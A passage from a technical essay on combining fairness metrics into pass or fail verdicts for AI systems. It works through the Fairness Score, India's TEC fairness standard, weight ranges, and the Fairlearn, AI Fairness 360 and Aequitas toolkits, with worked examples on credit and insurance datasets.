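| False positive rates | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The squares add up to 0.186, which gives a Bias Index of 0.19 and a Fairness Score of 0.81. The ratio contributes 60% of the total, although it describes the same two repayment rates as the difference. A perfect model would score only 0.83, because the first two metrics don't depend on the model.

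Developers may also refuse to share their training data. The procedure then skips the first two metrics, and the certificate has to mention this. For the lender, the score would rise to 0.89 without any change to the model.

The amount of compensation follows from the formula. With one protected attribute and a pass mark of 0.9, the Bias Index can be at most 0.1, so

d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² ≤ 0.01n

If every other metric is at its ideal value, a system can still score 0.9 when the remaining metric departs from its ideal by 0.1 × √n, where n is the number of metrics. This limit is 0.22 with five metrics and 0.32 with ten, so adding metrics on which a system does well allows a worse result on another. With k attributes, the limit is 0.1 × √(kn), or 0.39 for three attributes and five metrics. A system could then score 0.9 with a ratio of 0.61 for one attribute, far below the 0.8 required by the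 80% rule.

Squaring makes this stricter than a plain average, which would allow a single departure of 0.5 with five metrics. More generally, testers can control how much compensation to allow by raising the departures to a chosen power p, averaging them and taking the p-th root. The limit on a single departure is then 0.1 × n^(1/p) for n metrics. With five metrics it falls to 0.12 at p = 10, and as p grows it approaches 0.1, the limit under the worst-case rule.

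Agarwal and colleagues also have certifiers check each metric against the tolerance band. If a certificate requires every metric to be inside the band, one metric cannot compensate for another, but the score becomes redundant for the verdict, because the Bias Index cannot exceed 0.1 when no departure does. The score can change the verdict only if certifiers may use it to justify accepting a metric outside the band. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify whether this is allowed, writing only that a certificate can follow from all these observations.

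### India's fairness standard

In July 2023, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of India's Department of Telecommunications, released a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. News18's *AI Systems Can Now be Rated, Assessed for Fairness Via Standard Framework* reports that developers can certify their own systems or ask an external auditor to certify them.

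*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's method. Two of its three authors work at the TEC, and Avinash Agarwal also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Assessors first use a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low. They then choose metrics and thresholds for the use, and test the system in various scenarios. The standard uses the Bias Index for each protected attribute and the Fairness Score for the whole system, both measured from ideal values. Because assessors set the thresholds case by case, the 2022 paper's pass mark of 0.9 need not apply. With a tolerance of t across n metrics, a single metric can depart from its ideal value by up to t × √n.

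The standard concentrates on tabular data and supervised learning. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending it to images, text and large language models.

BSA (2023), a software industry group, objected that the draft prescribed how to score metrics even though it acknowledged that the right metrics depend on context. BSA had a commercial interest in lighter rules and also opposed third-party audits, but this objection is fair, because a fixed formula determines how much a good result on one metric can offset a bad result on another before anyone has looked at the context.

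The draft was voluntary, although it anticipated that some sector regulators might require certificates from outside auditors. India's telecom regulator has since moved towards compulsory assessments. According to Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), it published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 that would require operators to assess fairness, among other things, before they deploy or modify an AI system. The consultation ran until 27 November. Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) notes that the guidelines were not yet binding and left some key details for later. It is unclear whether a Fairness Score would satisfy the proposed requirement.

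### Measuring from a baseline

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source tool that implements the TEC standard. The tool takes users through the risk questionnaire, the choice of metrics and thresholds, and the tests, then produces a report for certification. It gives 95% confidence intervals for its metrics, but the formulas for the two scores do not include them.

The paper makes an important change to the Bias Index by measuring each metric's departure from the result of a baseline "fair" model instead of from the ideal value. Suppose the baseline has a gap of 0.30 on every metric. A new model with the same gaps gets a Bias Index of 0 and a perfect Fairness Score. A model with gaps of 0.05 gets a Bias Index of 0.25 and a Fairness Score of 0.75, so it fails because its gaps are smaller than the baseline's.

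This problem occurs in the paper's test on COMPAS data, where the baseline is further from the ideal on all five reported metrics than the model meant to show racial bias. The difference in favourable outcomes, for example, is 0.187 for the baseline and 0.106 for the other model. The baseline is therefore the less fair of the two, yet it gets a perfect result because it is measured from itself. The table may contain errors, though the flaw in the formula does not depend on its numbers. The text describes the baseline as close to parity, which does not match the table. By the paper's definitions, the equalised odds figure should also be at least twice the average odds figure, but the table gives the same value for both.

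A baseline can still help testers decide whether a new system is worse than the one it would replace. For that purpose, they should count only departures in the unfair direction and publish the baseline's own results. The certificate should then read "no less fair than the current system" rather than "fair".

### Using a range of weights

People who cannot agree on exact weights may agree on limits, such as giving each reading between 20% and 40% of the total weight. Pan and colleagues use such limits to compare responses from language models, following a method that Greco and colleagues published in 2008. Pan and colleagues declare a response the winner only if it wins under every permitted set of weights. The same idea works for compliance. A system passes if its lowest score under the permitted weights is at least zero, fails if its highest score is below zero, and otherwise has a mixed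 result.

Take a system with a margin of 0.6 on reading 1 and −0.4 on reading 2. If w is the weight on reading 1, the score is

S = 0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4

| Permitted weight on reading 1 | Range of scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | pass |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 0.3 | mixed |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to −0.1 | fail |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | mixed |

The last row permits every possible weight. The scores then run from the smallest margin to the largest, which gives the same three results as supervaluationism: passes all, fails all, and mixed. A range with only one set of weights gives the ordinary weighted rule. Testers can therefore move between the two by widening or narrowing the range.

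The calculation is easy with more readings too, because the highest and lowest scores always lie at the corners of the permitted range of weights. If each of the first lender's four readings must get a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, every corner gives one reading 0.40 and the others 0.20. The lender's score runs from −0.30, with the extra weight on demographic parity, to 0.06, with the extra weight on predictive parity. The result is therefore mixed, while equal weights would give a fail.

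If someone needs a definite answer, Pan and colleagues require the evaluator to declare the extra premise that produces it. Suppose the lender's stakeholders add that demographic parity deserves a weight of at least 0.30. The highest possible score drops to −0.12 and the lender fails. The report should state that the lender fails given this minimum weight, so that readers who reject the premise know they need not accept the verdict. Narrowing the range of weights can settle a mixed result, but it cannot reverse a pass or a fail that the wider range already produced.

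Pan and colleagues measured how much such premises add in practice using HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. The criteria were task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. The strict rule from TradeoffBench, which gives no winner whenever criteria conflict, settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 756, all with three criteria on one side and one on the other, and raised the share to 80.5%.

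The newly decided comparisons, which added the extra 2.5 percentage points, had more errors. Where people had named a clear overall winner, these comparisons contradicted them in 3.9% of cases (28 of 723), against 0.9% for the comparisons without a conflict. A 3.9% error rate is still low, so the declared limits on the weights usually led to the winner that people chose. But evaluators should report the two groups separately, because the combined error rate, just below 1%, would hide the difference.

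Errors were more common when trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion that favored the losing option. Pan and colleagues also tried a range that let this criterion have up to 55% of the weight, which withheld a winner in those cases. Their counts imply that 6.2% of the withheld decisions had been wrong (14 of 225), compared with 2.8% of the other new decisions (14 of 498). The error counts are small, but they suggest that some people gave safety more weight than the original limits allowed.

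Stakeholders who find it hard to name limits can judge a few example cases instead, and an evaluator can work out which weights fit their answers. Pan and colleagues simulated this with 80 people's past judgements of language model responses, using up to four conflicting comparisons from each person. No weights fitted two people's answers, possibly because those people were inconsistent or weren't adding up criteria at all. For the others, the inferred weights settled 110 further comparisons. Of the 106 with a clear winner, the weights contradicted the person's own overall choice in 16 (15%). Four answers are too few to support a certificate, but they may be enough to show stakeholders where they disagree.

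## The same published results under each rule

Invented counts can make almost any two rules disagree, so the rules should also be tested on published results. Agarwal and colleagues print every metric value behind their Fairness Scores, so their results can be used for this test. They accept a departure of up to 0.10 on each metric and a score of at least 0.9.

Two of Agarwal and colleagues' datasets have sex as the only protected attribute. German Credit contains 1,000 loans, and the model predicts which applicants are good credit risks. They tested the model on the original data and again on a version balanced so that equal shares of men and women were good risks. Health Insurance contains an insurer's customers, and the model predicts who would also buy vehicle insurance. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the test set is 15% of the records.

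The metric values and published Fairness Scores below come from the paper. The verdicts and all other results in the table and in the discussion of these datasets are new calculations from those values. Each of the five metrics counts as a separate reading, as in the Fairness Score, and all five have equal weight.

| | German Credit, original | German Credit, balanced | Health Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
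| *Departure from the ideal* | | | |
| Training data, difference | 0.085 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Training data, ratio | 0.118 (fail) | 0 | 0.248 (fail) |
| True positive rates | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| False positive rates | 0.133 (fail) | 0.167 (fail) | 0.010 |
| Average odds | 0.101 (fail) | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| *Result under each rule* | | | |
| Conjunctive | fail | fail | fail |
| Worst-case (smallest margin) | −0.33, fail | −0.67, fail | −1.48, fail |
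| Majority | 2 of 5, fail | 4 of 5, pass | 4 of 5, pass |
| Weighted average of margins | −0.01, fail | 0.41, pass | 0.39, pass |
| Fairness Score, as published | 0.896, fail | 0.914, pass | 0.888, fail |
| *Fairness Score with other metrics* | | | |
| Without the training-data metrics | 0.896, fail | 0.888, fail | 0.991, pass |
| Without the ratio | 0.900, pass | 0.903, pass | 0.981, pass |
| Average odds from the sizes of both gaps | 0.896, fail | 0.898, fail | 0.888, fail |

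### German Credit: a higher score and a wider gap

Balancing the data by sex changes the verdict from fail to pass under the majority rule, the weighted average and the Fairness Score. But it also worsens the worst result: among applicants who were bad risks, the model's approval rate was 13.3 percentage points higher for men than for women before balancing and 16.7 points higher afterwards. Both versions therefore fail under the conjunctive rule, and the original ranks higher under the worst-case rule.

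The higher score comes largely from the two metrics that describe the training data. Both are perfect because balancing equalised the rates they measure. Without them, the score falls from 0.896 before balancing to 0.888 afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues' procedure skips these metrics when a developer withholds the training data, so this developer would get a certificate only by sharing the data.

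The average odds figure also flatters the balanced version. In the original data, the model favoured men on both error rates. After balancing, it approved creditworthy women 8.9 points more often than creditworthy men, but still approved bad risks more often if they were men. The published metric keeps the signs of these two gaps, so they partly cancel:

(0.167 − 0.089) / 2 = 0.039

Averaging their sizes gives 0.128, which fails, and brings the Fairness Score down to 0.898. AI Fairness 360 includes both versions of the metric.

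Giving each reading one metric reverses the published result. If the testers keep the difference in the training data, the true positive rates and the false positive rates, and drop the ratio and the average as duplicates, the original data score 0.901 and pass, while the balanced data score 0.891 and fail.

The verdicts also depend on the threshold. According to *Fair Enough*, AI Fairness 360 treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. Under that range, the original data passes with a ratio of 0.88, and the model passes under the majority rule because it passes three of the five metrics.

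None of these verdicts is secure, because the test set is so small. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports 109 women among the dataset's 300 defaulters, so a test set of 15% of the original data would include only about 16 of them. Changing the decision for one of them would move the false positive rate for women by six points, and the original gap exceeds the threshold by only 3.3 points, so a careful tester would record "undetermined". The two tests also cover different applicants, because the procedure, as described, also draws the test set from the balanced data.

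*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that German Credit combines sex and marital status in one variable with coding mistakes, and that many fairness studies still extract sex from it. These results illustrate the rules but are poor evidence of how the bank treated men and women.

### Health Insurance: one metric decides

Health Insurance passes every metric except the ratio in the training data. The difference of 0.034 and the ratio of 0.75 imply that about 13.8% of men and 10.4% of women wanted vehicle insurance. At such low rates, the ratio is a much stricter test than the difference.

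This metric causes every fail in the Health Insurance column. It also accounts for 98% of the sum of squared departures, and without it the Fairness Score is 0.98. Counting the customers who did not want the insurance would change the ratio to 1.04, and the system would then pass under every rule.

The system passes under the weighted average but fails under the Fairness Score, although both use the same five departures with equal weights. The average departure is 0.061, well inside the tolerance. Squaring the departures gives the large one more influence, which raises the Bias Index to 0.112, just outside the tolerance.

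Agarwal and colleagues found "no significant bias" here, although 0.888 does not meet their pass mark. Their judgement is reasonable, because the model's error rates differ between men and women by only about one percentage point and the failed metric concerns only the training data. But they based it on the separate metrics rather than the score.

Other weights could turn the passes under the weighted average into fails. If the other four metrics share the remaining weight equally, Health Insurance fails once the ratio in the training data has more than 37% of the weight, and the balanced German Credit data fail once false positive rates have just over half. Few people would give the ratio that much weight, but a regulator worried about unaffordable loans might well give half to false positive rates.

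### Three protected attributes at once

Agarwal and colleagues also tested models on the UCI Adult census records, with race, gender and marital status as protected attributes. Five metrics for each attribute give 15 results per model. After balancing by gender, the model passes eight of the 15, a majority, but none of the five for marital status. It passes all five for gender and three for race. In the training data, unmarried people were only 22% as likely as married people to have a high income. The published Fairness Score of 0.70 clearly fails, as does the average margin of about −1.0.

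Counting by attribute would not help, because the model has a majority of passes on two of the three attributes. A majority rule that pools attributes lets fair treatment by gender make up for unfair treatment by marital status, even though gender bias and marital-status bias are different complaints from different people.

### How often readings disagree in practice

The choice of rule would seldom matter if readings nearly always agreed. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure the disagreement. Alsayed used two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, to judge whether two photographs show the same person, and compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates across four groups. The study's Fairness Disagreement Index rescales each metric from 0 to 1 and ranks the groups on it, then averages how far each pair of metrics differs in rescaled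 values and in rankings. A score of 0 means complete agreement. The main results were 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

This is weak evidence. The groups are defined by the initials of people's names, so they do not correspond to any demographic group. The index may also count agreement as disagreement, because high accuracy is good and a high false positive rate is bad, but the formulas do not reverse either scale. In the paper's example, all three metrics agree that the first group gets the best results and the fourth gets the worst, with accuracy falling from 0.90 to 0.83 and the false positive rate rising from 0.05 to 0.10. A new calculation from this example gives an index of about 0.91 without a reversal and about 0.02 with one.

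Even a corrected index would compare rankings of groups, not verdicts on a system. A more relevant result is that, as the model became stricter about what counts as a match, the gap in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates grew. The same model could therefore pass a test of the false positive gap and fail a test of the false negative gap.

*Fair Enough* reports the verdicts of 26 metrics on logistic regression models (a simple standard classifier), one trained on each of seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 23% and 77% of the verdicts were "unfair". The published verdicts imply that two metrics picked at random would disagree about 46% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because seven of the metrics are nearly useless for this purpose. Under six of them, almost every model counts as fair. The seventh, the overall selection rate,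 has an "ideal" value of zero, and every model counts as unfair under it. Without these seven, the figure is about 40%.

Among the best-known readings, measured by differences, demographic parity gave the same verdict as equal opportunity on six of the seven datasets, but the same verdict as predictive parity on only two. These counts are approximate because the published table has some inconsistencies. For German Credit, it shows a pass for the gap in true positive rates and a fail for the gap in false negative rates, although the two gaps are always the same size.

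This pattern arises because approving more people in a group tends to raise its approval, true positive and false positive rates together. It doesn't raise predictive value in the same way, because the extra people are often worse risks.

In IBM's early experiments with AI Fairness 360, four metrics of the first kind appeared to be correlated on plots of census data. They were equal opportunity, average odds and two versions of demographic parity. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this more thoroughly by applying eight methods for reducing bias to 32 prediction tasks. Across the 256 combinations, changes in demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds were positively correlated. The methods significantly raised the disadvantaged group's approval rate in 64% of cases and lowered the advantaged group's in 52%, which would tend to narrow the gaps that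 all three metrics measure.

Correlated metrics can give different verdicts on one model, as they did for German Credit. The study also left out predictive parity, where disagreement is most likely. Bargh and colleagues advise testers to compare the groups' base rates before relying on demographic parity, because that metric conflicts with equalised odds.

Fairness measures also give conflicting results in other kinds of system. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues found in *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) that recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or jobs, can be highly fair between groups but very unfair between individuals. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether measures of individual fairness could stand in for measures of group fairness. None consistently ranked models in nearly the same order as the group measures, defined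 as a Kendall correlation above 0.9. The closest match reached 0.71 to 0.79. In face recognition, *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compared five models by differences, by ratios and by a new measure based on sample size, and found that the choice of measure can change which model ranks as the most biased.

The disagreement is even wider among tests of bias in language models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on different bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. Results for gender and race on the same benchmark were more alike than results for gender on two different benchmarks, so results depended more on a test's design than on the group it was about.

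Some of these benchmarks may not measure bias. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, which asks about ambiguous social situations, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Another benchmark has models predict people's incomes and scores the predictions on demographic parity. Models with more general knowledge tended to do worse on it, perhaps because they know more about existing inequality. Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations as proof that the tests are poor, since bias may have several distinct dimensions. Either way, passing a majority of bias benchmarks is a poor basis for a certificate.

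The evidence therefore supports giving little weight to agreement among several metrics built from approval rates and error rates. A system that passes all of them still needs a separate test of predictive parity if anyone responsible considers that reading admissible.

### Comparing the rules

Testers can combine rules. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes the Inequity Rate, a face-recognition score from the US standards agency NIST. To calculate it, testers take the largest ratio between groups for each of two kinds of error, then combine the two ratios with weights. This applies a worst-case rule to groups and a weighted rule to errors, so a low ratio for one kind of error can offset a high ratio for the other, but no group's results can compensate for another's. The international standard for biometric systems requires differences and ratios for each group but does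 not prescribe a single score.

The table below compares the rules for combining readings. Each rule also assumes that the list contains only admissible readings and that testers finalized it before seeing the results.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it hides | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Failing any one reading is enough to withhold a pass | How many readings the system fails, how badly, and whether any useful system could pass them all | For a public claim that people with different readings should all be able to accept |
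| Worst-case | Margins on different readings are comparable, if the score is used for ranking | Every result except the worst | For comparing systems when one severe failure would do serious harm, if the score names the reading responsible |
| Majority | Every reading deserves equal weight, and none is a near-copy of another | Which readings the system fails, and by how much | When several independent judges apply the same reading; seldom for combining different readings |
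| Weighted average | The weights have a clear meaning, the margins share a scale, and a good result may offset a bad one | Failures that good results elsewhere have offset | For choosing between systems when the readings describe harms that people are willing to trade against each other |
| Fairness Score | The same as a weighted average, with equal weights on squared departures | Offset failures, duplicate metrics, and whether a result comes from the model or its training data | As a summary beside the separate results, when every metric must also meet its own threshold |
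| Range of weights | People can agree on limits for the weights | Which readings cause a mixed result | When people disagree about exact weights and will accept "mixed" as an answer |
| Weighted average with a floor | Some failures are too serious for anything to offset | Offset failures above the floor | When people accept limited trade-offs and can justify where the floor lies |

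## Building the profile with Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and other toolkits

All of these rules start from a separate result for each reading. Open-source toolkits can calculate most of those results, but each function contains choices that its user may not notice. The table below shows the results for one reading, equalised odds, from Fairlearn (a Python package), AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas (an audit tool from the University of Chicago). It uses the first invented lender, whose true positive rates are 80% and 75% and false positive rates are 30% and 15%. The thresholds are 0.10 for differences and 0.8 for ratios, and group A is the comparison group.

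| Function | What it calculates | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalised odds difference | Larger of the two gaps | 0.15 | fail |
| The same, with the "mean" option | Average of the two gaps | 0.10 | pass, exactly at the threshold |
| The same, with the "to overall" option | Largest distance from the rate for all applicants | 0.09 | pass |
| Fairlearn, equalised odds ratio | Smaller of the two ratios | 0.50 | fail |
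| AI Fairness 360, average odds difference | Average of the two gaps, keeping their signs | −0.10 | pass, exactly at the threshold |
| Aequitas, false positive rate parity | Group B's rate divided by group A's | 0.50 | fail |
| Aequitas, false negative rate parity | Group B's rate divided by group A's | 1.25 | pass, exactly at the upper limit |

A profile that gives only the toolkit's name and "equalised odds" does not determine the verdict. It also needs to state the function, its options and the toolkit's version.

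### Fairlearn: one result for each metric

The main tool in Fairlearn is MetricFrame. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, each person's group and any number of metrics. MetricFrame then calculates every metric for everyone together and for each group. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* works through an example with 18 people in three groups:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | People |
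|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Group b | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Group c | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Difference (highest minus lowest) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | |
| Ratio (lowest divided by highest) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | |
| Largest difference from the overall rate | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.19 | |

The last three rows combine results across groups, but MetricFrame still reports each metric separately, so its output is already close to a compliance profile. The user still has to supply the thresholds and verdicts.

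The merged rows don't show which group did worst, so a profile should include the rates for each group and the number of people each rate is calculated from. The false positive rates in the example differ by 1.00, the largest gap possible, but the underlying records show that they are calculated from only two people in group a and one in group b. The guide recommends printing the number of people in each group, which would be 4 and 6 here, but the false positive rates are calculated from only some of those people.

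Measuring each group's gap from the overall rate makes gaps look smaller. The overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so no group can be further from it than the highest and lowest groups are from each other. When two groups are the same size, the gap in approval rates halves. For the first lender, the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.105, and the margin on demographic parity improves from −1.1 to −0.05. Testers who use this option should set a stricter threshold.

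Fairlearn also has ready-made functions that return a single score. The user guide lists four: a difference and a ratio for each of demographic parity and equalised odds. The first lender fails all four. It passes equal opportunity and predictive parity, but the list includes neither. To test predictive parity, the user can give MetricFrame an ordinary precision function, which calculates the share of approved people who repay.

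Fairlearn generally merges only groups, but its equalised odds functions also merge the reading's two conditions. By default, the difference function returns the larger of the two gaps. Fairlearn added the mean as an option after a debate among its developers, recorded in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. The contributor who proposed an average wanted it for people who care equally about both error rates. One developer accepted the idea but disliked that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and generally advises people to compute the two separately. That advice suits a profile, which can include both numbers.

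### Control features, intervals and thresholds in Fairlearn

A single gap for a whole organisation can be misleading. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. If the user enters the department as a "control feature" in MetricFrame, Fairlearn returns a separate gap between men and women for each department.

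MetricFrame can also estimate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculating every result. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* suggests that about 100 samples can be enough. The guide's example uses quantiles of 0.159 and 0.841, which give an interval of about 68%, so a tester who copies the code has to change them to 0.025 and 0.975 for a 95% interval. MetricFrame's difference is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and its interval will usually lie above zero even if the groups are treated identically. The tester should therefore compare the interval with the threshold, not with zero.

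The 80% rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of discrimination but not proof. Fairlearn argues that the rule "has no validity" outside that setting, and that using it there may give an organisation a false sense of legal safety. A lender could still choose 0.8 as its own limit, but its profile should then name the lender as the source, not the law.

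Toolkit versions matter because functions change between releases. Fairlearn renamed one of MetricFrame's main arguments in version 0.7.0 and no longer develops the dashboard that older tutorials describe. According to piwheels' *fairlearn*, version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026. AI Fairness 360 changes more slowly. piwheels' *aif360* dates version 0.6.1 to 8 April 2024, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed it as the latest release in October 2026.

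### AI Fairness 360: many metrics and one index

*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, counted 71 metrics, and the number had grown to 77 by 2020. It justifies this variety by saying that no metric is best in every context. Mahoney and colleagues likewise advise using several metrics, chosen with experts and stakeholders. They add that the difference and ratio versions of a metric convey essentially the same information, so users can pick whichever they find comfortable. But when a threshold is applied, the two versions can give opposite verdicts, as they did for the invented shortlisting tool.

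The toolkit can print a metric's definition, value and ideal value, but an ideal value of zero doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. The names "disparate impact" and "statistical parity difference" are also ambiguous, because each can describe either the outcomes in a dataset or a model's predictions. For the first lender, the statistical parity difference is −0.20 for actual repayment and −0.21 for the model's approvals, and only the second figure describes the lender's decisions.

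The minus sign shows that group B does worse, because the user has to name a "privileged" group and the toolkit subtracts that group's rate. This makes the direction of a gap visible, but it causes trouble when a metric averages two gaps. AIF360, the toolkit's online documentation, defines the average odds difference as

[(FPR_B − FPR_A) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)] / 2

where A is the privileged group. The documentation describes a value of 0 as equality of odds. But opposite gaps can cancel, as they partly did in the balanced German Credit data. In April 2024 a user complained about the metric in AIF360's *Issues*, under a title that calls it "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The average odds error, which AIF360 also provides, averages the sizes of the gaps and is zero only if both are. It is the safer choice for a profile. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*,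 from another toolkit, uses the signed version and describes results between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, so a system with large opposite gaps could pass there too.

For people who need one number for both individual and group fairness, Mahoney and colleagues recommend the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures inequality in a "benefit", b, that each person gets from the model's errors. Anyone the model judges correctly has a benefit of 1. A person who gets a loan but would not repay it has 2, and a creditworthy person whom the model rejects has 0. With n people, an average benefit of μ and the usual exponent of 2, the index is

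GE = (1 / 2n) × Σ[(bᵢ / μ)² − 1]

A perfect model scores 0. The first lender has 21 people with a benefit of 2, 22 with 0 and 157 with 1, so it scores 0.109. The formula doesn't use the groups, so the index would still be 0.109 if all 22 wrongly rejected applicants had been in group B and all 21 mistaken approvals in group A.

The toolkit also has a version of the index for inequality between groups, which replaces each person's benefit with their group's average. Those averages are 1.00 in group A and 0.99 in group B, because mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections nearly balance within each group. The result is about 0.00001, where 0 means perfect equality, even though the lender's approval rates differ by 21 points. The index measures something real, but it has its own assumptions and doesn't summarise the other readings, so it shouldn't replace them in a profile.

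### What happened when users had to choose

IBM's researchers also built a web demonstration, and *AI Fairness 360* describes how its design changed. In early mock-ups, users chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because they weren't yet equipped to make those choices. The researchers then reduced the first step to a choice among three datasets. The page showed results for two protected attributes on all five metrics, and users could then compare them before and after an attempt to reduce the bias. User feedback also led the researchers to colour the range of values considered fair on each chart and to put the details in an overlay.

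The final design is a small compliance profile that shows ten results, each against its own threshold. It is encouraging evidence that a profile need not be too complicated for non-specialists, since users had more trouble choosing a metric than the researchers expected, and the researchers responded by showing them all five. But the evidence is thin, because it is the designers' own account and includes neither the number of users nor a measure of what they understood. The researchers also now made the difficult choices for the user. That works in a demonstration, but in a real audit someone has to answer for which metrics appear and where the coloured range ends.

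### Aequitas: parity with a reference group

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit for policymakers as well as data scientists. The toolkit divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. It then applies a conjunctive rule across groups, under which a system has parity on a metric only if every group's ratio lies between a threshold τ and 1/τ (0.8 to 1.25 when τ = 0.8).

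The choice of reference group can determine the verdict. Suppose a lender approves 40% of the reference group, 32% of a second group and 50% of a third. The ratios to the reference group are 0.80 and 1.25, and both pass. But the second group's rate is only 64% of the third's, which Fairlearn's ratio would show. The disparity would also fail the test if the reference were the group with the lowest rate, one of the options that Saleiro and colleagues mention.

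By default, Aequitas uses the largest group as the reference group. In its sample audit of COMPAS data, that is the 3,696 African-American defendants, so the tool compares white defendants with them. The audit checks six measures, including "statistical parity", which Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 use as another name for demographic parity. Aequitas calls demographic parity "impact parity" and uses "statistical parity" to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected, whatever the groups' sizes. Because the COMPAS file has only 18 Native American defendants, a system could select at most 22 African-American defendants and still meet this requirement at a threshold of 0.8. The sample audit selects 3,317 people in total. No useful system could pass, so a profile should give the formula for each metric as well as its name.

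### Decision trees choose one reading

Instead of combining readings, a tester can choose one by answering a few questions. Saleiro and colleagues suggest starting with how the decision affects people. Testers should concentrate on false positives if it could hurt them, as a fine would, and on false negatives if it helps them, as housing assistance does.

AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, uses a version of the Aequitas tree adapted into three questions. The user chooses equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions as the main concern, then picks the people whose treatment matters most, and finally says whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In AI Verify's example, a company wants qualified candidates to get job offers and a person makes the final decision, so the tree leads to equal true positive rates.

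The third question can reverse a verdict. Suppose the first lender is most worried about rejecting creditworthy people. If staff make the final decision, the example suggests a metric based on all creditworthy people, such as the false negative rate. Group B's rate is 0.05 higher, which passes. If the model decides, the tree would presumably lead to the false omission rate, the share of rejected people who would have repaid. That is 30% in group A (12 out of 40) and 16% in group B (10 out of 61), so the gap of 0.14 fails. The disadvantaged group also changes from B to A.

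By contrast, the choice between "wrong" and "correct" predictions often makes no difference, because AI Verify measures most metrics as differences, and the gap in false negative rates is always the same size as the gap in true positive rates. Its guide also swaps the definitions of false negative and false positive rates, which is another reason to write out the formula.

Trees are useful because they make people give reasons for a metric, but one person's answers hide every other reading. A lender's risk manager and a rejected applicant would probably answer differently, and both could be reasonable. It is better to have each stakeholder go through the tree separately and then put all the resulting readings in the profile, with the name of whoever chose each one.

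### When demographic data are incomplete

All of these toolkits need data on each person's group, and many organisations have incomplete records. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran many simulated audits on American census data. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of making it fairer and recommended one of the five. Tomar then withheld some people's race and sex from the methods and repeated the audit.

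The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases when data were missing. It changed in 53.8% of cases when Tomar kept all the data and reran the audit with a different random seed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Still, a reader who saw only the 37.3% would blame the missing data for instability that the audit already had.

One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates, shows why gaps should be reported with other measures. When it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for some combination of the two in 94.2% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ordinary reruns. Among the few versions accurate enough for an auditor to recommend, the figure was 61.7%, too uncertain to distinguish from 55.0%. The method also made the model less accurate for nearly everyone, with accuracy falling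 by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-off group. Part of that loss arises because plain accuracy gives more weight to common outcomes. A measure that weights both outcomes equally fell by 5.7 points overall.

Tomar proposes nine things that an audit should disclose. Three of them apply to audits that choose between methods: the list of methods, the rule for choosing, and which methods gave identical predictions. The other six also make sense for a profile of one system:

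- how much the results change when the audit is rerun
- how many people have no recorded group
- whether some groups have more missing records than others
- the gaps between combined groups, such as older women and younger men
- the lowest accuracy in any group, next to the overall accuracy
- which group is worst off, and how often a rerun changes the answer

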